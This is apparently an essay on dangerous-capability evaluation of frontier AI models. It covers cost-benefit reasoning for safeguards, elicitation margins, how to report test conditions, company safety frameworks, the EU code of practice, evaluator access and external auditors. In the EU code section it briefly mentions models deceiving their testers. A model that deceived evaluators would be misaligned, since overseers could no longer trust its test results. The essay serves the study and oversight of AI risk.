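A needless restriction harms users as well as the developer's sales. A company's security staff may lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own network, and a biologist may get refusals to routine questions. These losses are nearly certain but limited, and the developer can end them by lifting the restriction. An undetected dangerous capability will often do no harm, because nobody attempts the attack it could help with. If someone does, the damage could be enormous, and a developer that has released a model's weights can't take them back.

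Let $q$ be the chance that a model is really above the danger threshold, given its test score. Let $D$ be the expected damage from releasing such a model without extra protections, $e$ the share of that damage the protections would prevent, and $C$ their cost. The protections are worth having when

$$q\,e\,D > C$$

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose the harm would cost $200 billion, and that releasing a dangerous model without protections raises its probability by one percentage point. Then $D$ is $2 billion. If protections cost $50 million and prevent half the damage, they are worth having if $q$ exceeds 5%. The table applies this to a test with a threshold of 50%. All the numbers except those in OpenAI's definition are invented.

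| Test score | Chance that the model is really above 50% | Expected damage prevented | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | $400 million | Yes |
| 30% | 15% | $150 million | Yes |
| 20% | 5% | $50 million | Break-even |
| 10% | 1% | $10 million | No |

This developer should add protections at any score above 20%, which is a margin of 30 points. Withholding the model would prevent all the damage from its release, which averages $800 million at a score of 45%. If that cost $1 billion, withholding the model would not be justified even at that score. A developer could therefore use a wide margin for cheap measures, such as closer monitoring, and a narrow one for expensive measures.

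The second column depends on how much the score could rise with better elicitation. Developers could estimate this by re-testing older models with newer harnesses and comparing the results with the scores they have on record. A margin of 30 points is excessive if scores usually rise by five, but it may be too small if they sometimes rise by 37, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

The one-point rise in probability is harder to estimate. The forecasters who followed Active Site's trial put the risk of a catastrophic outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%, or 0.7% if a later trial found a large benefit from models. Using that half-point difference instead of one point would double the break-even value of $q$ to 10%. The result also depends on how harm is defined. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, far lower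 than OpenAI's, but attacks of that size are also more likely. None of the 12 companies in that assessment states what probability of severe harm it would accept, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation with a company's own numbers.

The example also gives a reason to pay for the trials that the first group wants. At a score of 30%, the developer spends $50 million on protections that have an 85% chance of being unnecessary. A test that showed for certain whether the protections were needed would save $0.85 \times 50 = 42.5$ million dollars on average, if it finished before the developer spent the money. No real trial would give complete certainty, but a developer can protect the model first and relax the protections if a good trial finds little danger.

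### Three habits from sensing research

Careful sensing researchers hold out a whole room, person or device for testing. Testers of a frontier model could similarly hold out a whole source of tasks, because dividing a single pool at random would leave near-copies in both the tuning and test sets. If they tune their prompts and tools on networks built by one team, they could measure the final score on networks that another team built with different software and defences. In a trial with people, they could exclude anyone who had helped to develop the prompts. The developer should also state whether the tasks are newer than the model's training data.

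Testing on held-out tasks helps prevent inflated scores, but it can't correct scores that weak elicitation has made too low. Testers also need to vary the conditions and report the score for each change separately, as Wi-Fi researchers do when they give one score for a new room and another for a new person. The table below shows how a report on a hacking test might do this, again with invented numbers.

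| What the testers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Better harness | 44% |
| Ten times the computing budget | 38% |
| Unfamiliar kind of network | 22% |
| Security team watching | 12% |

The four changed scores average 29%, so readers given only the average would think that conditions hardly matter. Changing one thing at a time also shows what caused each difference. Researchers in radio fingerprinting could not tell this when the day and the channel changed at the same time as a restart. However, a better harness may make better use of a larger budget, so testers should also try the two together.

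The last habit to adopt from sensing research is naming the hardware. Portner and colleagues could identify gain control as the cause of a loss of accuracy because they knew which receiver had made each recording. A report on a frontier model should likewise state the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the harness and its settings, and whether the safeguards were on. Changing two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so the model's name alone does not identify the system that produced a result.

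### Rewriting "30%, below the threshold"

Suppose a developer with a threshold of 50% writes, "The model scores 30%, below the threshold." A fuller version of this invented claim might read:

> On 3 November 2026, version 2.1 of the model, at its highest reasoning setting and with safeguards off, broke into 12 of 40 simulated company networks (30%, with a 95% range of 18% to 45%) with one attempt at each. Within ten attempts, it broke into 21 (52.5%). It worked without human help in version 4 of our harness, which provides a command line and keeps the model's reasoning between steps. Each attempt could use up to 20 million tokens, at a cost of about $150. No security team was watching in these tests; in a test with one watching, the model broke into 5 of the 40 networks within ten attempts. We did not test the model with a skilled hacker guiding it. We will repeat the test by 3 February 2027.

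The model is now below the threshold with one attempt, but above it with ten if no security team is watching. The short claim left this out because the threshold didn't specify the number of attempts or the defences. Developers need to specify both before the test. Otherwise, they can wait for the results and choose whichever condition gives the answer they want. A developer worried about criminals who can retry against poorly watched companies should use the 52.5% figure.

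Readers of the longer claim also learn what the developer left out. Even 52.5% could be too low, because a skilled user might get more from the model. The date of the next test matters because the result covers only what the model could do with the tools available in November 2026.

### What companies promise in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by SaferAI, scored the companies' published frameworks against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments and involve some subjective judgement, so a company may test more or less carefully than its score suggests.

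The companies differed widely on elicitation. OpenAI scored 90% for the methods it describes, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% for recognising that testers need to match realistic attackers. Five companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 100% on how often to repeat tests, because it specifies both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger a new test. Naver commits to testing every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft re-tests at least every six months to allow for better fine-tuning and tools. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on test frequency.

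Thresholds were vaguer, and eight companies scored 10% or less for stating them in numbers. Many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and even an excellent trial can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold that vague. Active Site estimated that models made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but someone would still have to decide whether that is meaningful.

OpenAI and Anthropic also included clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when judging their safeguards. In the cost example, this amounts to lowering $D$ because an attacker could use a rival's unprotected model anyway. The reasoning may be sound for one company, but if every company follows it, they can all weaken their protections.

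Vague wording may also be safer for a company legally. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to re-test within three months than one to re-test "as appropriate".

### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out more detailed expectations for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks. Developers can choose to follow the code as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, including by demanding access to a model or recalling it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's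 safety chapter as a minimum standard.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's rules on elicitation. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, reduce the chance that the model deceives them, and match both the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Matching attackers' abilities helps keep tests from understating the danger, and matching expected use makes them more realistic. But developers have to identify likely attackers before they can match them, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

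The code also requires tests by independent outside evaluators, but the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. One applies when a developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The other applies when a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Comparable scores are a weak basis for an exemption, because two models that score similarly in a poor harness may score very differently in a better one.

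### How much outside evaluators can see

The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means for each model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes the levels before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
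|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read its reasoning, use versions without safety training, switch filters off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tune it and see the probability it gives to each possible next token | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
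| 3 | Inspect and change its internal activity | Full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access would reduce errors in both directions. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and more time lets evaluators repeat a test in case the first result was a fluke. They consider level 1 the minimum under the code and think companies could already provide level 2. But the code can be read in other ways, and they had only public information about current practice. Their case for level 3 relies mostly on research with open models, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried that level of access on a closed one.

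In practice, evaluators have had far less time than even the lowest level specifies. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to reuse existing tests and can't do much with extra information.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Six US companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to outside review under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no new regulatory requirements.

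On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on 6 December that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

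Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who may be an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. One auditor might re-run a hacking test with a better harness, while another might only confirm that the company ran its own test on schedule. According to the SaferAI assessment, Anthropic's framework already limited its yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor doing that kind of review could approve the claim "30%, below the threshold" without asking about the number of attempts.

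Government testers are an alternative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. It also criticises a proposed framework under which the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. Government testers may not be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, part of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to the White House.

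### Reports that help attackers

A criminal could learn a tested method and its price from a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that full test transcripts might reveal dangerous details about pathogens, effective harnesses or weaknesses in safeguards. Evaluators could leak or misuse this material, and those who work for several companies might pass trade secrets from one company to another.

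They reply that developers can remove sensitive details that readers don't need to interpret the result, and give high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. Evaluators can also examine safeguards in a controlled environment, where their access expires and the system logs what they do.

Most of the details in the rewritten claim would pass this test. An attacker gains little from knowing the date, the number of attempts or that nobody was watching the network. The harness's code and the model's route into each network would help an attacker much more, and the public report can omit both. The cost is harder to judge because a price of $150 might encourage someone to try, but companies need that figure to decide how urgently to improve their defences.

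When a report is restricted, the public has to trust the few people who read it, and those readers need to be free to contradict the developer. None of the 12 companies promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
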